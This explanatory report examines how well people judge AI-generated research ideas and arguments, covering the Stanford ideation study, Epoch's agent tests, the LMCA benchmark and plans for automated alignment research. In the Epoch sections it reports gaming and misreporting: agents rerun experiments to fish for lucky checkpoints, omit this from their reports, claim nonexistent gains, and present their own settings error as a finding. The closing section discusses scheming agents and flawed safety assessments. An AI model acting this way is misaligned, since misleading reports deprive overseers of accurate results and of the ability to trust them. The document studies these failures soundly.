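People do better when they can test an AI's reasoning themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered law school test questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw its explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were higher than with any other form of support in the experiment, and only this group was more accurate than the model alone.

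AI-written explanations were useful for the logic questions but harmful in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. This may be because a logic question contains everything needed to check the argument, whereas people given an explanation of a long document might not read the document itself. Even with the logic questions, people missed more than half of the model's errors.

Prior knowledge can also help. Jones and colleagues found that true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been very confident of their original position. These participants may have known enough to notice what was wrong with a false argument. Less confident participants were easier to persuade, which is a problem for anyone who consults AI about things they don't know.

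Of the conditions that help people judge AI advice, prompt feedback about who was right has the clearest support. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because some later experiments ended with a question that participants had felt sure about. Without feedback, people followed helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, and the researchers found no evidence that people favored models with a good record.

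People therefore learned some caution after just four conversations about questions with definite answers, but only if somebody told them the answers. Conceptual research has no such answers, so a researcher could consult a persuasive but unreliable AI for years without learning to trust it less.

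## Do experts' first judgements of AI research survive testing?

Experiments provide feedback, but it may arrive months after a researcher has decided that an idea is good. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, who work at Stanford University in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, measured how much that feedback changes experts' opinions. Experts first rated written research ideas, and other researchers later carried out some of them.

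### Ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 NLP researchers wrote research ideas. Then 79 reviewers, including some of those researchers, rated human and AI ideas without knowing which were which.

The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025). For each topic, the system generated about 4,000 short ideas, dropped the near-duplicates, and expanded the remaining 5% or so into full proposals. The model then compared these proposals in pairs over five rounds to find the strongest.

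The reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, though slightly less feasible. Si and his co-authors warned at the time that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed having researchers carry out the ideas.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

The results of that follow-up appeared a year later in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In the study, 43 researchers each turned one idea into a finished project. Participants named the topics they preferred, and the team randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics without telling them whether it came from a person or the AI. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people.

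Participants had three months to run the proposed experiments and write a short paper. They could adjust the details of an experiment but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average and received $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and the code. Each project received four or five reviews, which took an average of 52.5 minutes each.

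The table shows average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after this work. "Effectiveness" meant how well reviewers expected the method to work at the proposal stage and, afterwards, how well it had worked.

| | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 to 4.73 | 4.91 to 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 to 3.90 | 4.40 to 4.48 | 1.84 |
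| Effectiveness | 6.00 to 4.13 | 4.83 to 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 to 3.41 | 4.60 to 3.97 | 1.35 |

The last column is the fall in the AI ideas' score minus the fall in the human ideas' score. Subtracting the human fall allows for the possibility that reviewers are harsher on finished papers than on proposals, which may be why the human ideas also lost 0.63 points overall. All four differences are statistically significant.

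The AI ideas also went from leading on all four measures to trailing on all four. But the differences between the final scores are not statistically significant when each idea counts as one observation. Most become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project share its strengths and weaknesses, so the first analysis is safer. The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

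Luck in the first ratings is unlikely to explain the fall, because the team assigned ideas at random. If it had picked ideas for their high scores, some would have dropped on a second rating because their first reviewers had been unusually generous. Effort is a more plausible concern, because participants spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. However, the reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality, and almost the same score for how faithfully the project followed the original idea.

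The first scores weren't much help in choosing between ideas either. In most cases they correlated only weakly with the final scores, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once somebody had carried them out. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI would help, but they at least knew roughly which tasks it would help with most.

### What the first reviewers missed

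Reviewers of the proposals couldn't see results, so many assumed the method would work. One said an AI idea could be a "solid paper" if its experiments succeeded, but added that the result was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and one gave a low score to an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

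That kind of disappointment doesn't mean the first reviewers reasoned badly. But they also rarely mentioned weaknesses that were easier to foresee from the proposals, such as a need for a lot of computing power, missing comparisons with existing methods, or uncertainty about whether the method would work elsewhere. Si and colleagues think seeing real experiments prompted the later reviewers to notice these problems.

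Some AI proposals also promised more than anyone could reasonably deliver. One planned to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers in different languages, which was a major reason reviewers had liked it. The participant who took it on used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had really improved. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Even without those six, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the difference.

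The selection process may have contributed too. Claude chose the strongest of about 200 proposals per topic without seeing any results, which could favour proposals that look good on paper. The human ideas weren't selected this way. Si and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting a language model and had to be testable within three months. Projects that involve training large models or collecting a lot of data might turn out differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how ideas from current models would do.

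*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall spread of AI ideas with the spread of ideas in published papers, so it can't show whether better models have made the fall smaller. But an expert who reads a proposal from a 2026 model still has to judge it without results, as the reviewers did in 2024.

### Reading the same proposals with suspicion

A reader can test a first impression of an idea by looking for a particular flaw, as well as by carrying the idea out. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 NLP experts to assume that AI-generated research documents contained copied work and to search for the sources.

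The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of them with a slightly cheaper version of the system from the 2024 study. Four were examples that Si's team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that produces complete research papers. Experts gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if it took a significant part from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to ask whether they agreed with the experts.

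The authors whom the researchers contacted confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases where the researchers couldn't reach the authors raises the figure to 36%. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher, because searching for sources is laborious and the experts had limited time.

Five of the 14 published examples received a confirmed 4 or 5 (two of the four from the Stanford team and three of the ten from The AI Scientist), compared with seven of the 36 new proposals. The numbers are too small to show that the published examples were worse, but the people who chose them had evidently not spotted the overlap.

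The software had missed it too. The Stanford system searched an academic database for up to 100 similar papers, had Claude compare each proposal with the ten most relevant, and discarded any that were substantially the same. This removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also tested other tools, including the commercial service Turnitin, on proposals they had deliberately copied from known papers, and found the tools inadequate. AI reviewers may not catch the problem either, because research discussed in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* found that they focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with experts.

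The 24% figure doesn't show whether AI borrows more than people do, because the experts didn't examine human proposals with the same suspicion. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers may also have been quick to see their own work in the AI proposals. However, Gupta and Pruthi published the proposals, the scores and the experts' explanations, so readers can compare the documents themselves.

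A copied method may still work, and finding it may save a researcher time. But the AI has then done what a literature search does, without citing the source. Someone who counts the method as a new discovery will overstate the uplift, even if every experiment succeeds.

### When agents report their own success

AI agents can now carry out experiments as well as propose them, so errors can go unnoticed at more stages. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, the research group whose capabilities index METR used at Anthropic. Epoch asked agents to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

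Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. It achieved 15% at equal training time and without the parts that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, although its report claimed one.

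Epoch's researchers found out why by checking the results and reading the agents' working records. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, knowing that random variation would make some scores look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only briefly and only for some of the measures. Sol's report left them out.

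Suppose a method does nothing, and its scores vary from run to run in a bell curve around the old average, with standard deviation σ. On average, one run will show no improvement, but the best of five will beat the old average by about 1.16σ, and the best of ten by about 1.54σ. Every score is real, but a reader who sees only the best one can't tell that the method is useless.

The reports also described their methods in detail without making clear how little they did, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue, so someone could check each sentence and still be misled. The missing information was in the records of the runs.

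GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it got the best score by rebuilding part of the method. It didn't mention SDPO in its report, but Epoch's researchers noticed that the model had searched the starting code for that name. A reader who didn't know the paper could easily have mistaken the result for a new discovery, as reviewers had with some of the 2024 proposals.

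Matching SDPO is a demanding standard, because most human projects don't produce a method good enough to become a benchmark for others. The result also concerns a single research problem. So the low scores don't show that agents are useless for research, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. The misleading reports are a separate problem, because they forced the researchers to check every result, which uses up some of the time an agent is supposed to save.

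### Work that falls short of an employer's standard

Epoch has also tested models on its own everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that neither model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although the two had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Four other models also fell short.

A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had explained how Epoch judges such work. It tested Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and four other models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds details of the set-up. There were 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the background information a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

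Epoch scored the results against requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so this score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if it had come from a person.

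Some of the failures were obvious. Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one. But GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that a quick reader would probably miss. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment was real and the 22% was counted correctly, so to see the problem, a reader would have had to ask why the answers were missing and then check the settings.

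An earlier, smaller test produced a similar failure. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. The new site worked and looked impressive at first, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original. Ho could see this because he had the original to compare it with, which somebody asking for a website for a new economic model would not have.

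Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written. The draft looked all right on the surface, but after giving about 40 comments over two rounds, he still found so many small errors that he would rather have started again. Those models are now out of date, and Epoch has since begun to automate part of its work. Before the October test, Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Dropping that task lowered the average, so the 65% slightly understates what the models could do across all of Epoch's work.

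Work that fails the standard can still be useful, because an employee might fix a flawed draft faster than they could write a new one. Epoch scored the quality of unaided AI work, not how much time a person would save by starting from it, so its results don't contradict employees who say AI helps them. But those employees can estimate the benefit only after finding and fixing the mistakes.

### Reporting uplift before the test

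In 2024, the Stanford reviewers rated the AI system's ideas 0.79 points higher overall than those of human experts. After the experiments, the same ideas scored 0.56 points lower than the experts' ideas. A report of uplift made as soon as an idea or paper is finished includes a prediction that the work will hold up, even though it may sound like a statement about the past.

The cost of testing matters as well as the result. If coming up with an idea takes I hours, testing it takes E hours, and a share s of the ideas survive, then on average:

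hours per sound result = (I + E) / s

Suppose a researcher needs ten hours to develop an idea without AI and one hour with it, and testing an idea takes 100 hours, close to the average in the Stanford study. The shares of ideas that survive testing are hypothetical.

| | Hours per idea | Hours per test | Share that survive | Hours per sound result | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10 | 100 | 40% | 275 | |
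| AI ideas, equally good | 1 | 100 | 40% | 253 | 1.09 |
| AI ideas, less reliable | 1 | 100 | 30% | 337 | 0.82 |
| AI ideas, less reliable, with faster tests | 1 | 10 | 30% | 37 | 7.5 |

All three cases with AI look the same on the day the idea is ready, but their uplift ranges from 0.82 (a loss) to 7.5. With 100-hour tests, the tenfold saving disappears if the share of ideas that survive drops from 40% to below 37%.

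The last row is increasingly relevant because agents can run many experiments themselves. If their tests are as reliable as a person's, AI could bring large gains even when many of its ideas fail. But an agent that repeats runs until one looks good, or that mistakes its own error for a discovery, speeds up testing by making it less reliable, so some bad ideas will count as sound results.

Models change while researchers wait for a proper test. By the time Si and colleagues published their results, newer models had overtaken the one that produced the ideas. Owen and Bye had the same problem. Developers released new models before Epoch had finished its report, and their training data probably included SDPO, so Epoch could no longer test whether they would have discovered it. The best-tested results may therefore come from models that a company no longer uses, so a company that wants to know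 its current uplift must rely partly on work that nobody has tested yet.

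## Can experts judge an argument when nobody knows the answer?

The Stanford team could eventually test the ideas that reviewers had rated. Many questions in ethics, or about AI systems that don't exist yet, can't be tested this way. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the correct answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

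Most philosophical questions fit this definition, including whether people have free will. It excludes questions such as whether a chemical causes cancer, because researchers can collect evidence, and mathematical questions, because a proof can settle them. Many subjects include both conceptual questions and other kinds. In voting theory, whether a set of rules contradicts itself is a mathematical question, but whether a rule captures what people mean by "fair" is a conceptual one.

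### Rating the argument instead of the conclusion

It is hard to tell whether a person or an AI reasons well about a question when nobody knows the answer. Cooper and colleagues address this by having experts rate arguments, with enough context to see what each argument is responding to.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions often depend on more than consequences, or that the theory has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. Nobody has to know whether utilitarianism is true to see that both objections are reasonable if Alice hasn't addressed them. If she has limited her theory to finite cases, the second objection becomes nearly irrelevant. The first objection is more central to the theory, but it will always rely on intuition, while Bob could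 make the second very hard to dispute.

The approach assumes that experts disagree less about arguments than about conclusions, and that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues admit that the first assumption is hard to justify in theory, but they point out that people on both sides of big philosophical debates often accept that the same arguments matter, even though few of these debates have ever ended. For the second assumption, they note that people typically reach their philosophical views by building and weighing arguments. This support is weaker, because people who have disagreed for decades have been weighing arguments too.

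### How the ratings work

The dataset is called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each entry pairs a position text, which makes a claim or argument, with a critique of it. The topics include decision theory (the study of rational choice), ethics, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions in the 2025 version came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, and some came from students' philosophy coursework. AI models wrote about half of the critiques.

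LMCA has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, and clarity is how well a careful reader can tell what it means. "Dead weight" is the share that contributes nothing to the argument. Experts also record whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and give it an overall rating.

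The two most important dimensions combine by multiplication:

extent of refutation = centrality × strength

Suppose a position rests on two independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either is enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Disproving one claim lowers this to 50%, a fall of one-third, so an attack on that claim has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5 and it refutes about one-sixth of the position.

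The overall rating starts from this product, and experts then adjust it for insight, precision and errors. A perfect refutation in unclear, error-filled text might get only 0.5. Several rules stop a critique from scoring well on appearance alone. Saying that most philosophers reject a view counts for nothing unless the critic also gives a reason to reject it. Complaining that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" adds nothing unless the critic names them. If a position is ambiguous, experts mainly judge the critique against the plausible reading on which it does worst.

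Experts rate each critique without seeing who or what wrote it, or what other experts thought of it. A short entry takes about 5 to 15 minutes. If their ratings differ greatly, the experts discuss why, and an expert who had overlooked something can add a revised rating. The dataset keeps both ratings.

The team also looked for critiques that are hard for AI models to judge. It generated many critiques, had its best AI judges rate them, and selected some on which the judges disagreed. Models are therefore likely to do worse on LMCA than on a random sample of arguments, and this selection explains part of the gap between models and experts.

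### A critique that sounds right

Many philosophers hold that facts about how things are can't by themselves establish how they ought to be. One position in LMCA is an attempt to prove them wrong:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to this position, both premises are purely factual, since one is about what somebody believes and the other about whether her beliefs are true. If so, a moral conclusion follows from facts alone.

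One critic replied that premise 1 "already contains an 'ought'". According to a longer critique, the problem was in premise 2. The table shows how three experts rated both critiques and how Claude Opus 4 rated the shorter one.

| | "Ought" in premise 1: experts | "Ought" in premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | "Ought" in premise 2: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
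| Correctness | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.90, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Premise 1 makes no moral claim, because it uses the word "ought" only to report what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can accept the premise without contradiction, just as someone who knows the Earth is round can accept that another person believes it is flat.

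Premise 2 makes the moral claim, although the word "ought" doesn't appear in it. To reach the conclusion, the reader has to accept that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes somebody ought to do something, they really ought to do it. A person who accepts premise 1 but denies that Bertie has this duty has to reject premise 2, and they reject it because they disagree with her about morality. The longer critique succeeds because it identifies this premise and explains why the argument needs it.

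Claude Opus 4 nearly noticed this. It wrote that premise 1 "describes what someone believes", but then concluded that the premise contained a hidden moral claim anyway and praised the critique for its precision. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models some rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes. Opus 4 dates from 2025, so the example illustrates the kind of error but doesn't show how often current models make it.

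Both critics concluded that the argument fails to derive a moral claim from facts. Anyone judging only that conclusion would have rated them the same, but the experts gave them almost opposite ratings. The experts could do this without deciding whether a better argument might succeed. This example is easy, however, because a reader can check the flaw by logic. Other critiques depend on how plausible an intuition is, which gives experts less to check.

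### What the scores measure

Epoch AI, which also publishes LMCA results, describes the current score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If m is the model's rating of an argument, h is the experts' average, and m̄ and h̄ are the means across all the arguments, then:

score = 100 × Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²]

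A model scores well if it rates arguments above its own average when experts rate them above the experts' average, even if the ratings themselves differ. If the experts gave three arguments 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that gave them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would score 100.

Using correlation avoids a problem that Cooper and colleagues found with some other measures. In 2025, only a few leading models had a smaller average squared error than a judge who gave every critique the same rating, a little over 0.3. Models that were too generous or too extreme lost points even when they put the critiques in roughly the right order. But a high correlation doesn't show that a model's rating of 0.9 means the same thing as an expert's.

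Experts' ratings contain some error, so even an ideal judge would not match them perfectly. From how closely the experts agreed with one another, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible ratings would have a correlation of about 0.85, for a score of 85. In a simple model, an expert rating R is the sum of the argument's true quality Q and an error E that is unrelated to Q:

R = Q + E

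correlation between Q and R = √(variance of Q / variance of R)

A correlation of 0.85 then means that quality accounts for about 72% of the variation in ratings (0.85²) and error for the other 28%.

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other benchmarks into an index. One of these, ACCoRD, tests whether a model's answers on conceptual questions are logically consistent. For example, if one copy of the model estimates the probability of A and another estimates the probability of A and B together, the second estimate should never be higher than the first. The full set has close to 14,000 of these constraints, all written by AI, but only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved count towards the index.

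Checking consistency doesn't require expert opinion, so ACCoRD can reveal some errors that experts and models share. But it can't show that an answer is right, because a model that put both probabilities at 50% would pass the test above whatever A and B were. Cooper and colleagues mainly treat inconsistency as a warning, because if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people have good reason not to trust its reasoning on those questions.

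The third benchmark, DTBench, is about choices in which other agents can predict what someone will do, or are copies of them. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take a small, visible sum. A reliable predictor has put a larger sum in the box only if it predicted that the player would leave the visible sum behind. Philosophers disagree about whether the player should take both. Epoch AI explains that the score is based on 407 questions with objectively correct answers, and that another 130 unscored questions ask about attitudes to problems like this. A second expert checked every answer, and random guessing would get 40% right. Because the scored questions have known answers, DTBench tests skills that are useful in conceptual work more than judgement on conceptual questions themselves.

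The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) is a weighted average of the three scores:

CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

With ceilings of about 85, 100 and 100, the highest realistic score is 0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval 71.5 to 75.7). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that part of the index no longer separates the best models. The top scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below their ceilings.

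Fable 5 had a lower CRI score than Opus 5, although it was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, so conceptual reasoning may not improve along with other abilities. But the comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 refused to answer some questions, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those.

Cooper and colleagues developed the index with Anthropic, where two of the index's six creators work. The results cover models from several companies, but outsiders who want to examine the underlying arguments and ratings have to ask Redwood Research for the LMCA dataset.

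### METR's use of LMCA

METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. It had access to the model for ten business days. Another task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research and development, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess whether the model was aligned.

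Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which includes METR's summary, rates the model's research abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1 but far short of replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Anthropic also reports that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with its conclusions.

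This finding concerns the evidence as a whole, and LMCA could supply only a small part of it. A low score would suggest that researchers can't safely hand a model the judgements that no experiment will check, but a high score would not show that those judgements make research faster, because LMCA doesn't measure how much time people save or what they produce. METR called its evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

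### How much depends on one person

Emery Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA. Other people gave at most 695 of the 2,140 ratings, so for more than half of the arguments, the "average of the experts" is Cooper's rating alone.

The team's main reply is that other experts mostly agree with her. The 2025 paper compared the other experts' ratings with her initial ratings, using a measure that combines the differences on all the dimensions, where 0 means perfect agreement. The table also shows the difference for GPT-5, the best model at the time, on the same critiques.

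| Expert | Critiques that both experts rated | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three experts' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, although the confidence intervals overlap for Kastner. The ratings evidently reflect more than one person's taste. But the three experts work with Cooper at Redwood Research and helped her write the paper, so the comparison can't show whether philosophers with different training would agree as closely.

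The team also had four to six people rate the same 52 critiques and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. They were supposed to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. Individual experts' ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. Some of this convergence could still be social, since people who talk for hours may move towards each other's views without noticing. GPT-5's ratings differed from the final average by 0.169, but this comparison favours the experts because their own ratings are part of that average.

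Cooper's first ratings were among the less accurate by this standard, with a difference of 0.123. When she rechecked her work before the discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. She had AI judgements to compare with, but the team had the impression that rechecking helped much more than the AI did. Experts who judge an argument once, in a few minutes, may therefore miss things they could have found alone.

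Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. After the discussion, almost all the remaining differences were 0.3 or less. In one case, the experts closely agreed about a critique's strength but disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This is the most direct support for the idea that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about the answer, but it is only one case.

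Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free because only other people's actions can limit freedom. The critic compared a person born without legs with one whose government had removed theirs at birth, and argued that both are equally unfree to walk. Three experts gave the critique 0.70 or more overall, but Cooper gave it 0.35. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, which careful reading can't settle. If this had been one of the critiques that only Cooper rated, a model that agreed with the other three experts would have lost points.

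A second disagreement concerned a proposal to force every district to match the country's ethnic proportions. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live, and the overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The experts couldn't agree on whether anyone making such a proposal would already have considered such an obvious objection.

### When style gives the source away

Hiding who wrote a critique doesn't help much if an expert can guess. Cooper and colleagues admit they can often tell when an AI has written one. An expert who expects AI critiques to be weak may read one less generously or miss a good point in it.

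A model could also do quite well on the dataset by judging style, without following the arguments. AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves almost always have high ratings, so a model could prefer text that resembles the researchers' own. Cooper and colleagues suspect that using this shortcut would not be difficult, but they didn't measure how much of any model's score comes from it.

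The researchers may well be right about their own critiques, since they had little reason to write long bad ones. But they also belong to the group that rates those critiques. Somebody could check this by rewriting all the critiques in the same style and seeing whether the experts and the models still gave the same ratings.

### When experts share a mistake

Agreement among experts shows that their ratings are reproducible. If several experts independently reject a critique, carelessness or mood is unlikely to be the reason, and a model that rates the same critique highly has probably missed something. The experts could still be wrong, because people with similar training may make the same mistake.

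The estimated ceiling doesn't allow for this. Suppose the experts share a bias B that is unrelated to both quality and their individual errors:

R = Q + B + E

Suppose true quality (Q) accounts for 50% of the variation in ratings, the experts' shared bias (B) for 22% and error (E) for 28%. Experts would agree with one another just as much if there were no bias and Q accounted for 72%, so their agreement can't show which is the case. But a judge who saw the true quality of every argument would have a correlation of only 0.71 (√0.50) with the ratings, while one who also repeated the experts' bias perfectly would reach 0.85 (√0.72), so the benchmark would rank the better judge lower.

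Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest AI judges, which gave her a chance to notice when a model was right. Rechecking this way can correct some mistakes, but it would not reveal mistakes that she and the models share. Shared mistakes are quite possible, because models learn from text by many of the same philosophers the experts have read.

The danger grows if developers use the ratings for training. Cooper and colleagues hope that better measurement will help improve models' conceptual reasoning. But a model trained to match the ratings would learn the experts' good judgements and also any mistakes they share, much as RLHF can reward errors that raters miss. Both would raise its score, so learning the mistakes would also look like progress.

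Experts' reasons are better evidence than their agreement alone. Readers can check for themselves whether premise 1 makes a moral claim, so they don't have to trust the three experts about Aunt Dahlia. But a reader who doesn't share an expert's intuition about the freedom comparison learns little from the rating except that some experts have that intuition.

Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to approach the ceiling on LMCA in about August 2027. As models approach it, the ratings will become less informative. A model that reasoned better than the experts would still lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Someone would have to re-examine the individual arguments, perhaps with the model's help, to find out who was right.

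### From judging a critique to building a theory

A person who can recognise a bad objection may still be unable to think of a good one. To test whether a model can think of good objections, Cooper and colleagues ask it to write a new one to a position that already has, for example, three rated objections. A second model rates the new objection, using the rubric and the three examples as a guide. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add objection writing to the index, which for now covers only judging.

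Finding one flaw in a finished position, as the model has to do here, is only a small part of conceptual research. A researcher developing a new theory has to choose a question worth asking, decide what the key terms mean, and fit many considerations together. Experts can rate a critique in minutes because most of that work has already been done. A new theory may take weeks to understand, and experts may disagree about which parts of it matter.

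Experts also can't rate objections that nobody has thought of. If the objection that would refute a theory is missing, they could judge all the existing ones correctly and still accept the theory. An uplift study that used expert ratings to compare work done with and without AI would have the same problem, unless its reviewers also looked for objections of their own.

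## Could automated alignment research produce a convincing but wrong case for safety?

A company that accepts a flawed argument that its next AI system is safe may deploy a dangerous system, whereas little harm follows if experts overrate an objection to utilitarianism. AI may soon produce much of the research behind arguments that AI systems are safe. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) writes in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* that automating safety research is the main plan of many AI companies.

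Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a typical version of the plan. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments and confirm that these agents aren't scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The agents then help gather evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe. They do a larger share of the work in each round, and once they outperform people at every relevant task, they take main responsibility for it.

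Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates:

P(next agent is not scheming | evidence)

The assessment may be a detailed written case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If it is favourable enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Developers hope that each step from one agent to the next is small enough for the current agents to manage.

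If an assessment wrongly clears an untrustworthy agent, that agent then works on the next assessment. If, for illustration, each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no agent intends harm, ordinary mistakes could leave developers confident in a badly misaligned system. The plan could also fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next system, but Bowkis and colleagues set these possibilities aside.

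### How errors could survive without sabotage

The argument starts from the premise that human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. A safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. One is judging how much researchers can learn about the system that matters by studying stand-ins, such as weaker models. The other is combining many uncertain findings into one estimate.

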